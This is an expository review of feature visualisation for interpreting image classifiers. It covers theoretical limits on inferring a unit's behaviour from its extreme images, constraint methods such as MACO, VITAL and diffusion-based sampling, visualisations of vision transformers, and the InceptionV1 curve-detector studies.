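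The test was based on one network, ten classes and only output units, although researchers mostly want visualisations for hidden units. A method can also pass the test and still mislead. Suppose that cows always stand on grass in the training photographs, and that a unit responds to the grass. The network would process a realistic picture of cows on grass along the same path as natural images, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. Failing the test is more informative than passing it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports that at least one later method passes, while ordinary visualisations again do badly. Natural exemplars pass automatically because they are photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why exemplars help people more than visualisations do.

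### Predicting a unit from its extremes

A better optimiser might produce pictures that take a more natural path through the network. The theoretical part of the paper therefore assumes an ideal optimiser, which always finds the true maximum, and analyses what a person could infer from its results.

The researchers treat a unit as a function f. It takes an image x, which is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. Feature visualisation supplies four pieces of information about it:

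Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

Here x_max is the image that activates the unit most and f_max is its activation, while x_min and f_min are the image and activation at the other extreme. Many papers print only x_max, and readers can't easily guess x_min from it. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) reports that, in late layers, the images that most excite a feature and those that most inhibit it often look unrelated.

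A decoder, written D, is any rule that turns these four pieces of information into a prediction of the unit's activation for every possible image. It could be a computer program or a person who studies the two pictures and forms expectations. The theorems hold for any decoder, however sophisticated the program or skilled the person. The decoder's error is the largest gap between predicted and actual activation over all images, written ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞.

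Proposition 1 sets a low baseline. A decoder can ignore the pictures and always predict the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. Since the activation always lies between f_min and f_max, this prediction is never wrong by more than half the range. For example, if activations run from 0 to 1, always predicting 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5. Pictures that explain the unit should let a decoder guarantee a smaller maximum error.

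According to Theorem 1, they do not. For every decoder D and every unit f in any of several broad classes, the class contains another function f′ with the same visualisation, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

The proof needs only two simple functions of a single input. Suppose a unit's activation is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0, and highest at x = 1, where it is 1. One function that fits this description stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. Another climbs steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. The decoder receives the same information about both and must make the same prediction. At x = 0.5, however, the first function gives 0 and the other gives 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (The flat stretches create ties for the lowest and highest points. Tilting them very slightly removes the ties and barely changes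 the error.)

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the decoder only has to determine whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same pair of functions shows that the decoder can still fail. At every x between 0.25 and 0.75, one function is closer to its maximum and the other is closer to its minimum, so either answer is wrong for one of them.

If a user already knows something about the unit, there are fewer functions it could be. Geirhos and colleagues tabulate the results for different assumptions about the unit, using three definitions of reliable prediction: predicting the exact activation for any image, predicting it to within a chosen error, and predicting whether it is above or below the midpoint.

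| What the user knows about the unit | Exact activation? | Within a chosen error? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No | No |
| It belongs to a network that fits some set of data as well as possible | No | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate L (Lipschitz) | No | No | Only for small L |
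| It consists of flat pieces joined together (piecewise affine) | No | No | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as inputs increase (monotonic) | No | No | No |
| Its graph never rises above a straight line joining two of its points (convex) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant (affine), with two or more inputs | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
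| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that a single decoder gives the right answer for every function in the class and every image, and "No" means that no decoder can guarantee this. In nearly every "No" row, the result is stronger: for any function in the class, apart from a few special cases such as constants, the decoder gives a wrong answer for some function with the same visualisation. Affine functions have more exceptions.

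One pair of functions accounts for several rows because both are monotonic and piecewise affine, and a large enough network can compute either of them exactly. The piecewise affine row is especially relevant to image classifiers because a network that computes weighted sums and sets negative numbers to zero produces a piecewise affine function.

Some assumptions help but do not provide a full guarantee. A convex function cannot rise steeply early on and then level off, which rules out one of the two functions in the proof. Knowing that a unit is convex might therefore reduce the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter, but no further. A limit on how fast the activation can change also helps if it is less than twice the slope of a straight line from minimum to maximum, because the functions in the proof are that steep.

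Geirhos and colleagues point out that networks with lower limits also tend to be harder to fool with adversarial examples. This fits Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's finding that visualisations helped people more on a network trained to resist such examples than on its ordinary version. But one comparison between two networks can't show that the limit was the reason.

### An example with two pixels

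It may seem surprising that affine functions still cause trouble, since they are only weighted sums. An image with two pixels is enough to see why. Let a and b be the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and consider two units:

f(a, b) = 0.9a + 0.1b

g(a, b) = 0.1a + 0.9b

The activation of f depends almost entirely on the first pixel, and that of g on the second. Yet both units have their minimum of 0 when both pixels are black, at (0, 0), and their maximum of 1 when both are white, at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical.

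When the first pixel is white and the other is black, at (1, 0), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. A decoder has to give the same answer for both because they share a visualisation. If it answers 0.5, it is wrong by 0.4 for each unit, and any other answer increases its error for one of them. The visualisation therefore doesn't show whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same visualisation would fit wa + (1 − w)b for any w between 0 and 1. That function's activation at (1, 0) is w, so the visualisation is compatible with any activation between 0 and 1.

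For an affine unit, the maximally activating image is white wherever extra brightness raises the activation and black wherever it lowers it. The difference between f_max and f_min also gives the sum of the weights' absolute values. But the image doesn't show which pixels matter most, because a pixel appears at full strength however small its weight.

If a unit is an affine function of one input, the visualisation determines the function completely. Such a function has the form wx + c, so its graph is a straight line, and the visualisation gives two points on that line. If the activation is 0.2 at x = 0 and 0.8 at x = 1, the function must be 0.2 + 0.6x, and its value at x = 0.25 must be 0.35. With two inputs, the graph is a plane, and infinitely many planes pass through the same two points. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so two points leave far more of the function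 undetermined.

Geirhos and colleagues prove the two-input case with a minimum at (0, 1) and a maximum at (1, 0). Their proof also states that a user can always recover the function exactly if its minimum is at (0, 0), but f and g are counterexamples. The theorem still holds, and visualisations are ambiguous in more cases than the paper states.

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer equally well. The problem is not limited to images. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations in general are identifiable, using networks so small that every candidate explanation can be listed.

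A penalty of the kind that researchers add in practice would separate the two units in this example. Suppose the optimiser maximises the activation minus half the sum of the squared pixel values. For f, it would maximise

0.9a + 0.1b − 0.5(a² + b²)

The best image is then (0.9, 0.1), with one bright pixel and one dark one, while for g it is (0.1, 0.9). Each image now shows which pixel matters. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty could make affine functions predictable.

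A maximally activating image reveals less about a unit deep inside a network than about an affine unit. At the best image, the slope of the activation balances the slope of the penalty, so the image reveals how the activation would respond to small changes to it. An affine function has the same slope everywhere, so knowing it at one point is enough. But a deep unit's slope varies from image to image, and may be very different at a synthetic image than at a photograph.

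### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorems rule out any guarantee that a reader can predict a unit's behaviour from its visualisation, but they do not show that visualisations of trained units are usually wrong. For every unit that a reader predicts correctly, there is another function with the same visualisation that the reader would get wrong, but training might rarely produce that function. The theory is therefore compatible with the above-chance scores in the Tübingen experiments. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are realistic because a network could easily learn such simple functions. They concede that the training data may make these functions more or less likely, and they leave open how often they occur.

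The table's row for networks that fit their data as well as possible does not fully answer this question, because it assumes less knowledge than a researcher usually has. To prove that result, Geirhos and colleagues take the same two functions and invent a set of data that each would fit perfectly. The user in the theorem knows that the unit belongs to a well-trained network but not which data it learned from. Someone who studies an ImageNet classifier knows the data and, for an output unit, also the class. This knowledge, which the theorem leaves out, could make some functions far more plausible than others. However, if a researcher needs it to predict the unit's behaviour, the image alone is not enough.

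The theorems also cover every possible image, including random static, but researchers mainly care about photographs. A decoder that was right about every photograph and badly wrong about one pattern of static would count as a failure.

Natural exemplars have the same problem. As Geirhos and colleagues note, two units can have the same five or ten most activating photographs and still respond very differently to other photographs, even similar ones. The theory is therefore no reason to prefer exemplars to visualisations. The evidence favouring exemplars comes from the path test and the experiments with people.

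Researchers can sometimes check a visualisation against a known answer. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes such a check on a model that predicts human brain activity. One target was the fusiform face area, a region known to respond strongly to faces. The optimised image produced a predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. The paper presents the image as evidence that the method can recover what the region responds to, but notes that the model isn't treating it as a face "in any everyday sense". The result shows that an image can point to the right subject while producing a response far outside the normal range, but not how often images would point to the right subject when nobody knew the answer beforehand.

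Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a link between their theory and human performance. If simple functions are easier to infer from their extremes, people should do better on units whose activation changes roughly linearly. For 84 units of InceptionV1, the researchers started feature visualisation from photographs that already activated the unit strongly. They measured how much the direction of the optimisation changed between steps, since it would not change for an affine function. Units with steadier directions in the first few steps were easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and people's scores. The correlation weakened when the researchers included later steps, and there was essentially none (0.02) when they instead measured how far the whole path strayed from a straight line. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and the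 result seems to depend heavily on how they measured linearity.

Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a regulator should not rely on visualisations to audit a model that someone else has trained.

For ordinary research, they advise using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. They also recommend combining visualisations with natural exemplars and running the path test on any new method. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which applies feature visualisation to models that classify tissue and cancer, similarly advises readers to treat the pictures as "conceptual representations" and not as faithful reconstructions of how the model decides.

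### Using more than the extremes

The theorems limit what someone can learn from a unit's extremes, but anyone who has the network can collect other evidence. In the two-pixel example, measuring the activation at (1, 0) distinguishes f from g. Understanding a real unit takes many more measurements, and the hard part is choosing them.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they search for the image that most excites a cell. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) points out that such an image describes only the peak of the cell's response, not the shape of the curve around it. The paper describes an alternative method that starts from many natural images and estimates which small change to each would alter the response most. This can reveal behaviour that a single best image misses. For example, an ON-OFF cell in the retina responds both when light increases and when it decreases,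 so the change that excites it most depends on the starting image.

The images that activate a unit least can also matter. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studies visual neurons in monkeys, many of which fire steadily at rest and fire less in response to particular features. The researchers used a computer model of each neuron to find which of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs would excite it most and which would suppress it most. They write that looking only at the exciting images would capture "only half of the encoding axis". The same concern applies to published visualisations of artificial units that show only the maximum.

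Two theoretical papers from December 2025 obtain guarantees by changing what the user knows or wants to know. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers explanations that match a neuron to a concept from a list, such as "striped". A researcher calculates how closely the neuron's activations follow each concept over a sample of images and chooses a concept that matches well. The danger is that the match is a fluke of the sample. The paper defines the gap as

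g = sup over c in C of [ ŝim(f, c) − sim(f, c) ]

where C is the list of concepts, ŝim is the similarity measured on the sample and sim is the true similarity. The gap is the largest amount by which the sample overstates the match for any concept on the list. By limiting this gap, the paper can guarantee that a concept with a high measured similarity really does match the neuron closely.

This does not conflict with the impossibility results, because the researcher now has a sample of responses and wants to know only how well a concept matches them overall, which is much easier than predicting the activation for every image. The guarantee also depends on the list of concepts. If none of them describes the neuron well, the method can show only that the best match is poor.

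*Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (2025) instead makes the strong assumption that the function is a sum of ridge functions, each of which depends only on how far the input lies along one direction. Both f and g in the two-pixel example are ridge functions. The paper shows that this assumption makes it possible to recover the features even under superposition. Geirhos and colleagues proposed two ways forward, assuming much more about the network or abandoning activation maximisation, and this paper takes the first. Whether the result helps with a real image classifier depends on how closely the classifier's units fit the assumed form.

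## Making visualisations look natural

The image that activates a unit most is usually unreadable static, so readable visualisations depend on constraints that researchers add. Newer constraints produce much clearer pictures, but a clearer picture may reveal more about the unit or mostly reflect the constraint, and looking at the picture is not enough to tell which.

### Why plain optimisation produces static

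Any image can be broken down into waves, which are patterns of light and dark stripes. High-frequency waves have fine stripes and low-frequency waves have broad ones. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, but plain activation maximisation mostly adds high ones. It adjusts each pixel independently of its neighbours, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large rise in activation without forming a shape.

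The network's architecture may cause some of the noise. Many convolutional networks move their filters two or more pixels at a time, or merge neighbouring values, so some pixels enter more calculations than others and the gradient contains a fine grid pattern. The blog post *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* leans towards this explanation, which would make removing the noise harmless, but also asks how anyone knows that the network isn't using features hidden in it.

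Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a reason to take that worry seriously. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to each image:

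E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

To find out whether such textures exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs very slightly so that a trained network gave them a wrong label, then relabelled each photograph to match the network's mistake. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the new networks reached 63.3% accuracy when the wrong labels were random. Accuracy was 43.7% when every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently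 pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs and predict their classes.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making explanations readable by constraining them hides features the network uses. The experiment supports this for small alterations to photographs. It does not show that the static in a visualisation consists of the same patterns, because activation maximisation starts from noise and can change the image without limit. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not. Some of the static could resemble these bugs, and a researcher who removes all of it can't know how much of each kind it contained.

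### Constraining the frequencies

Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image during optimisation reduces the static, but also weakens real edges. Another method is to apply random transformations. Before each step, the program slightly shifts, rotates or rescales the image, so the optimiser maximises the average activation over many versions. A fine pattern that works only in one exact position loses its effect, while an eye is still recognisable after moving three pixels. According to the *Possible research directions* post, Olah's team relied mainly on these transformations in its circuits research on InceptionV1, and only sometimes penalised high frequencies, for aesthetic reasons.

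The method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described in *Feature Visualization* adds a change of variables. The optimiser adjusts the waves z instead of the pixels, and a set of weights w amplifies the low frequencies:

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

Here F⁻¹ turns waves back into an image and ⊙ multiplies each wave by its weight. This doesn't rule out any image, but it makes broad shapes easier to reach than fine ones. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), which uses a similar technique, notes that the technique may also change which of the activation's many peaks the optimiser climbs, which could affect what the picture shows.

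In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that this Fourier method fails on modern networks, however many transformations they add. They averaged the frequencies in visualisations of a vision transformer's 1,000 outputs and found much more high-frequency energy than in ImageNet photographs. They did not find this excess in older networks such as VGG.

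Their own method, MACO, describes each wave by its magnitude r, which is its strength, and its phase φ, which determines where its stripes fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

φ* = arg max over φ of E_τ[ a( τ( F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)) ) ) ]

As before, a is the activation, and τ is a random transformation. MACO needs only two kinds, random crops and added noise. The optimiser can't fill the image with static because the total strength of the fine waves never changes.

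However, MACO fixes the energy at each frequency to the same values for every unit, including units that respond to fine detail. A regular pattern of stripes across the whole frame has most of its energy in a few frequencies, so MACO cannot produce one even if that is what a unit detects. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the frequencies of natural images. They also found that, for a vision transformer called FlexiViT, MACO images reached a class score of about 5 with the crops and noise, and 11.7 without them.

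MACO images did better than Fourier images on the researchers' three automatic measures. They were closer to photographs of their class in the network's intermediate layers, and somewhat closer to natural images in the last layer of a separate network. Six other classifiers also recognised them more often. For images made from FlexiViT, these classifiers gave the intended label to 64–96% of MACO images and 25–61% of Fourier images. Like the path test, the first measure compares the network's responses to synthetic and real images, but it gives a distance rather than a score relative to how similar photographs are to one another.

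Fel and colleagues then had 174 people predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate an output unit more. They changed the task that Zimmermann and colleagues had used in 2021, because in a pilot with 42 people, even those who saw no visualisations answered 83% of trials correctly on average. One of the covering squares had usually landed on the background, which made the answer obvious, so they moved it onto another object or another part of the same object. In the main study, the odds of a correct answer were two to two and a half times as high with MACO as with no visualisations. The Fourier method gave no significant advantage over showing no visualisations.

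This experiment is some of the best evidence that a constraint can make visualisations more useful as well as more attractive, because participants had to predict the network's behaviour. It covered only 19 classes and no hidden units. Also, no group saw natural exemplars, which had done at least as well as visualisations in the Tübingen experiments.

### Borrowing from photographs

A stronger constraint uses a second network, the generator, which has learned to produce realistic images from a list of numbers. The optimiser adjusts the list until the resulting image activates the chosen unit. The images look convincing even for large classifiers, but it is hard to tell which features come from the classifier and which from the generator. If the generator has mostly learned to produce faces, a face in the image is weak evidence about what the unit detects.

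In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) use statistics from photographs instead of a generator. For an output unit, they choose 50 photographs of the class at random. For a hidden unit, they use the 50 small patches of photographs that activate it most. They then adjust a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those for the photographs.

The method compares the synthetic image with photographs by sorting each channel's values. Suppose one channel outputs 3, 1 and 2 at three positions of the synthetic image, and 5, 9 and 4 at three positions of a photograph. The program matches the largest value with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, so the synthetic image's targets are 9, 4 and 5. The differences are 6, 3 and 3, so the mean squared error is 18, and the optimiser changes the pixels to reduce it. If there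 are many photographs, the program first averages their sorted values. An image that repeated the same dog's eye forty times would produce more high values in the eye channels than the photographs do, so the method discourages this kind of repetition, which spoils many visualisations.

Photographs that excite a unit also share features that have nothing to do with it, such as grass behind an animal. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight every activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. They normally leave this weighting out for output units. When they applied it to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture showed little besides the cap. They describe a trade-off between showing the whole mushroom, as people expect, and showing the part that the classifier seems to rely on most. Their standard picture of a class may therefore include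 parts that the classifier hardly uses.

They tested how often each network gave its own visualisations the intended label, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, gave them that label.

| Images | ResNet-50: network's own label correct | ResNet-50: CLIP correct | ViT-L-16: network's own label correct | ViT-L-16: CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21% | 7% | 25% | 2% |
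| MACO | 29% | 13% | 44% | 4% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 99.8% | 68% |
| Correctly classified photographs | – | 69% | – | 65% |

VITAL's images are about as recognisable to CLIP as photographs, but much of this comes from the reference images. In a further experiment, adding 5, 10 and then 20 photographs of other things to the reference set for each ResNet-50 class lowered CLIP's accuracy from 67% to 61%, 56% and 47%. ResNet-50 still gave at least 99.8% of the pictures the intended label. The classifier had not changed, and its labels did not reflect the decline in the pictures.

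The evidence that ResNet-50 processes VITAL images naturally has a similar weakness. In the network's second-to-last layer, VITAL's images of five dog breeds lay among photographs of the same breed, while the Fourier images all fell at a single point far from all of them. But VITAL optimises images to match activations in the network, so some resemblance is guaranteed. Neither Görgün and colleagues nor Fel and colleagues ran the path test, which would compare many layers.

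For 90 hidden units of ResNet-50, the researchers also compared each method's images with the 50 photographs that activated the unit most. A VITAL image produced the higher activation about 56% of the time, a Fourier image 31% and a MACO image 26%. In InceptionV1, synthetic images had activated units about ten times as strongly as natural ones. In ResNet-50, a newer network, Fourier and MACO images often activated units less strongly than photographs did, even though both methods are meant to maximise activation.

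In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's pictures as better matches for class names and for the patches that excited hidden units. They also described the class pictures more accurately in their own words. VITAL had an advantage because the patches came from the same kind of set it had used to make its pictures. In a second study, 42 people did the task with partly covered photographs. For nine hidden units they scored 95% with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. There was no comparison group without pictures, and such a group scored 83% in Fel and colleagues' pilot.

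VITAL has trouble with complex scenes and the arrangement of parts. Sorting helps explain this because it compares how often each activation value occurs in a channel, but not where it occurs. An image could match the statistics of cat photographs quite well even if the cat's eyes were in the wrong place.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the search for a single best image is itself a mistake. In their method, published in May 2026, they start from p, the distribution of natural images, and look for a new distribution q in which the chosen feature is more active on average. Among all distributions that reach a required average activation m, they choose the one closest to p:

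minimise KL(q ‖ p), subject to E_q[ s(x) ] ≥ m

The feature's activation is s(x), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · e^(βs(x)) / Z

where β grows with the required activation and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that 90% of images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 3. With β = 1, the shares become about 67%, 18% and 15%. The most exciting images are now fifteen times as common, but the milder ones remain, so a set of samples shows more of the feature's range than its peak.

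This way of writing the problem shows what a penalty does. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the highest point of

e^(s(x)) · e^(−λR(x))

The second factor takes the place of p(x). A researcher who penalises differences between neighbouring pixels in effect assumes that smooth images are common and detailed ones rare. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the picture mixes the feature with this hand-made assumption, which adds bias. The most probable sample from a distribution can also be very untypical of it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but almost every real sequence contains around 60 heads.

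Nobody has a formula for p, so the researchers approximate it with a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise. At each step, their program estimates the finished image, calculates how to raise the feature's activation, and nudges the image that way. They applied this method to 100 randomly chosen features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv3. They compared it with MACO and with a method that searches for a text prompt whose generated images activate the feature, setting all three to reach similar activations.

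Four people and two language models scored sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a shared idea, without knowing which method had made them. The people gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for the prompt method. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for the new method's images. Neither result shows that the descriptions were correct, because the raters did not have to predict how the feature would respond to a new image.

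A diffusion model is also a learned image prior, so it shares the problem of earlier generators. It replaces a crude assumption about images with a much better one, but it will still produce natural-looking scenes for a feature that responds partly to faint, unnatural texture. Zhou and colleagues admit that their prior may miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". Whether this counts as bias depends on the researcher's aim. The prior is appropriate for finding which natural images excite a feature, but much less so for finding everything that excites it.

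In one of their own demonstrations, they guided the diffusion model with both a feature and a text description, and gradually strengthened the text. The feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18, while the content of the images changed greatly. Very different natural-looking pictures can therefore activate a feature about equally, so which one the reader sees depends on something other than the feature.

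### Visualising vision transformers

Vision transformers pose an extra problem, because visualisations of their attention layers are almost all unreadable. For each image patch, attention computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys across patches to set how much weight each patch's value gets when it is passed on. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) tried to visualise single entries in these lists, but got high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers.

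Ghiasi and colleagues had more success with the small network that processes each patch after attention. In the model they mainly studied, this network expands a patch's 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses them again. They maximised one of the 3,072 numbers, summed over all patches, while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and applying random shifts, colour changes and noise. The pictures progressed from textures in early layers to objects in deep ones, and they produced similar results for 38 models.

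They suggest that the 768 numbers hold too many features at once (superposition), and that the wider layer has room to separate them. This is plausible, but the wider layer's 3,072 numbers have also passed through a function that pushes most negative values close to zero, which may also make each unit more likely to represent a single feature.

Ghiasi and colleagues paired each visualisation with photographs and a map of where the feature responded. In one case the synthetic picture suggested gravel, and the photograph that activated the feature most showed a lizard on a pebbly road. The map was bright on the stones and dark on the lizard, which confirmed that the feature responded to gravel, although the photograph and map might have been enough to show this without the synthetic picture. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) omits synthetic pictures and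 shows the individual patches that activate a feature most, because many early features respond to only a few patches in an image.

Later methods have not removed the difficulty. In Fel and colleagues' experiment, people found the vision transformer harder to predict than either convolutional network. Görgün and colleagues report that some classes of one transformer, such as "scorpion", are not clearly recognisable in VITAL's pictures. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* tested a transformer that sorts images of bowel tissue into nine types. When four pathologists labelled real images, their agreement was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.31 when they labelled the model's class visualisations.

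### Tuning the method until the pictures make sense

Researchers choose among all these constraints largely by looking at the results. The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that readable pictures therefore can't be used to test whether a network's units are intelligible. It says that adjusting the visualisation method until a network's pictures seem to make sense is like trying one statistical analysis after another on the same data until a result is significant.

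Such choices are easy to find in published work. The pathology study maximised raw class scores because these gave the most recognisable images. Ghiasi and colleagues concentrated on the layer that produced readable pictures. Görgün and colleagues found that MACO's pictures were easier to read at a higher resolution, but ResNet-50 gave the intended label to only 2% of them, compared with 29% at its normal resolution. A researcher choosing by readability would therefore have picked the resolution that worked worse for the network.

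*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, a brain-encoder study from May 2026, shows both the problem and a partial answer to it. The study optimised images for seven brain regions through a model built on a vision transformer. Its optimised face image produced a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.039 for a line drawing of one. The optimised image's response was about four times the photograph's, but this is only a rough estimate because the study tested a single photograph.

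A strong response did not make an image easy to interpret. The most face-like image was not the one with the highest predicted response, and the researchers put the clearest face their method had produced into the main figure. They recommend choosing representative images by inspection. When they allowed colour, the response rose only from 0.339 to 0.343, but the optimiser covered the face with fine texture. They preferred the grey version and regard the texture as an exploit, which may be right but cannot be established from the response alone.

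However, they used identical settings and no generator for all seven regions. Early visual areas gave small edges, the face area gave eyes, noses and mouths from all five starting points, and a motion area gave streaks. A constraint shared by every region cannot by itself explain these differences. Such comparisons are better evidence than any single attractive picture if researchers fix the settings first and show every result.

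Even a readable picture doesn't show that a unit is a natural part to study. The *Possible research directions* post points out that, in 2014, researchers reported that random mixtures of units gave results that looked about as meaningful as those from single units. If random mixtures pass the same test, we learn little about single units when they pass it.

The essay does not argue for giving up feature visualisation. When nobody has a clear hypothesis about a unit, researchers have to explore first, and a method tuned for readability is good at suggesting a hypothesis because it shows the most intelligible part of what the unit does. They then need to test the hypothesis with an experiment designed without using the visualisation. If a unit seems to detect gravel, for example, they could collect new photographs with and without gravel and measure the unit's activation on each.

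## The curve-detector circuit in InceptionV1

Researchers seldom follow up a visualisation with independent tests that could refute it. Their most thorough tests of this kind were on ten units of InceptionV1 that appear to detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines what these units respond to, and *Curve Circuits* (2021), by largely the same team, explains how the network builds them. This is the best-documented circuit in any vision model, which makes it a good example of what circuit analysis can achieve and how much work it takes.

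### What the units respond to

The ten units are in an early layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels that bend in a particular direction, such as an upright arch, and responds less as the curve turns away from that direction. Cammarata and colleagues divided the statement "these units detect curves" into four claims: that curves themselves, rather than something that often appears alongside them, cause the response; that each unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that each unit has no other function; and that the ten units together cover every orientation.

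Feature visualisation supports the first and third claims. It produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded the optimiser for making its images differ. But a visualisation shows only what a unit responds to most strongly, so they also examined the full range of unit 379's responses to photographs. Before the network turns negative values into zero, this unit's average value is about −200, and it is positive in only 11% of cases. The image patches with the highest values show curves like the one in the visualisation. Weakly positive patches tend to show curves that are too flat or slightly tilted, patches near zero mostly show straight lines, and the most negative patches show curves turned more than 45 degrees away.

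Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 patches by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and the strongest activations almost always went with curves. But because strong activations are very rare, it is hard to tell how many curves the unit misses. Suppose 10 patches in 10,000 activate it strongly and all of them show curves, while 1% of the other 9,990 are mislabelled as curves. About 100 of the 110 labelled curves would have produced a weak response or none. The real data had this pattern, but a small rate of labelling error is enough to create it, and the researchers attribute at least part of it to such errors.

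They therefore estimated how much each level of activation contributes to the unit's total output by multiplying the level by how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output, and the other 45% came from patches that Cammarata had not put in either group.

To investigate these patches, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer by its weight, which gives its contribution to unit 379. They then synthesised an image of what the contributing units respond to. Many of these images contained faint curves that the labeller had overlooked, and the researchers concluded that the unit sometimes detects curves better than a person does. They may be right, but their evidence against the labeller consists of images built from earlier units that mostly detect lines and curves themselves. Such images are likely to contain curved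 strokes whatever the photograph shows.

Drawn stimuli avoid this problem because the researcher knows exactly what is in them. The team generated curves of many orientations and radii, and the best of these drawings activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference, so the units respond to quite a general range of curves. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. The exact strength of the response was very sensitive to orientation and curvature, and barely visible changes in either could shift it by several standard deviations.

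In the rotation test, the researchers gradually rotated photographs that activated one unit. As that unit's response faded, the unit with the next preferred orientation began to respond. This is good evidence that the ten units detect rotated copies of one pattern, but weaker evidence that they cover every orientation, because the researchers' plots show two large gaps and some smaller ones. The researchers suggest that "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help fill these gaps.

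### Reading the weights

These experiments treat a unit as a black box. To see how the curve detectors work, Olah and colleagues examined the weights connecting them to the previous layer, which contains simpler curve detectors and line detectors. Each pair of connected units has a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. The later unit is therefore excited by short pieces of curve that run in the right direction at each point along that shape. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they inhibit the later unit.

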